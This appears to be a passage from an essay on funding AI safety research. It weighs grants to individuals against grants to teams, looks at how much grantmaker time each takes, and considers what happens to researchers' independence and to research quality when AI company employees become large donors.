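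If the money does arrive, large grants will be much easier to make. In the cost comparison, granting $1 million takes 240 hours of grantmakers' time for individuals and 80 for a team. To spend $100 million a year, a funder would need about 12 full-time grantmakers for individuals or four for teams. Funding only individuals would also mean finding 1,000 solo researchers, but a 2025 count put the whole technical AI safety field at about 600 full-time equivalents. A few very large grants take even less work. The nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That grant is slightly larger than everything the LTFF gave away in nine years.

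Convenience is a poor reason to choose a project, but a lack of evaluators already limits what funders can support, as Astral Codex Ten found in both its first round and its 2025 round. Busy new donors will face the same problem. Lightcone Commons advises them to set aside about 50 hours per round to choose projects themselves, or about 10 to decide which evaluators to trust. Most will presumably rely on evaluators, which would give a small group control over a great deal of money.

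The argument that individuals are cheap is also weaker when donors have more money. A donor with plenty of money and too few good researchers to fund has little reason to pay those researchers 70% of a normal salary, and at equal pay they cost almost as much as a team of the same size. Such a donor should worry less about what a year of work costs and more about whether the researcher is doing their best work. This favors organizations and good hosts for most people, and generous multi-year grants for the few who work best alone.

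The case for independence grows stronger, however, if employees of AI companies become the main donors to safety research, because organizations will then have the same reason as individuals to avoid offending them. Many of these donors may be happy to fund their employer's critics, but researchers can't be sure of that, and donors whose wealth is mostly company stock lose money when a critic succeeds. Both individuals and organizations would be safer with money from several unrelated sources. The LTFF's closure removed one of the funders that had tried to be such a source.

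Large sums could also lower the quality of the research. In a debate about government funding, Wentworth argued that a sudden $100 billion for alignment would attract people whose projects were called alignment research but had no real use. Once these people were the majority, newcomers would learn from them, and officials would usually get expert advice from them too. He thought funders' understanding of the subject mattered most. His opponent replied that universities support plenty of specialized research that politicians don't understand, and credited France's success in mathematics partly to its large number of secure, publicly funded posts.

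Many Anthropic employees understand alignment far better than a politician does, so Wentworth's warning applies less to money they direct themselves than to money they hand over to someone else. The French example is less reassuring than it sounds, because mathematicians can check a proof, while alignment researchers often can't agree on whether a result matters. For theory, doubling the number of posts could easily produce less than twice the progress.

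Even a very rich funder can keep making small grants without using much staff time. Suppose it has $100 million a year, gives $95 million to teams in grants of $1 million, and spends the other $5 million on 100 first grants of $50,000. At the rates used earlier, the small grants would take 1,200 hours, about 60% of one full-time grantmaker's year, while the large ones would take 7,600. Some of those 100 people would go on to found the organizations that receive the larger grants, and a few might have a good idea that only needs one person.
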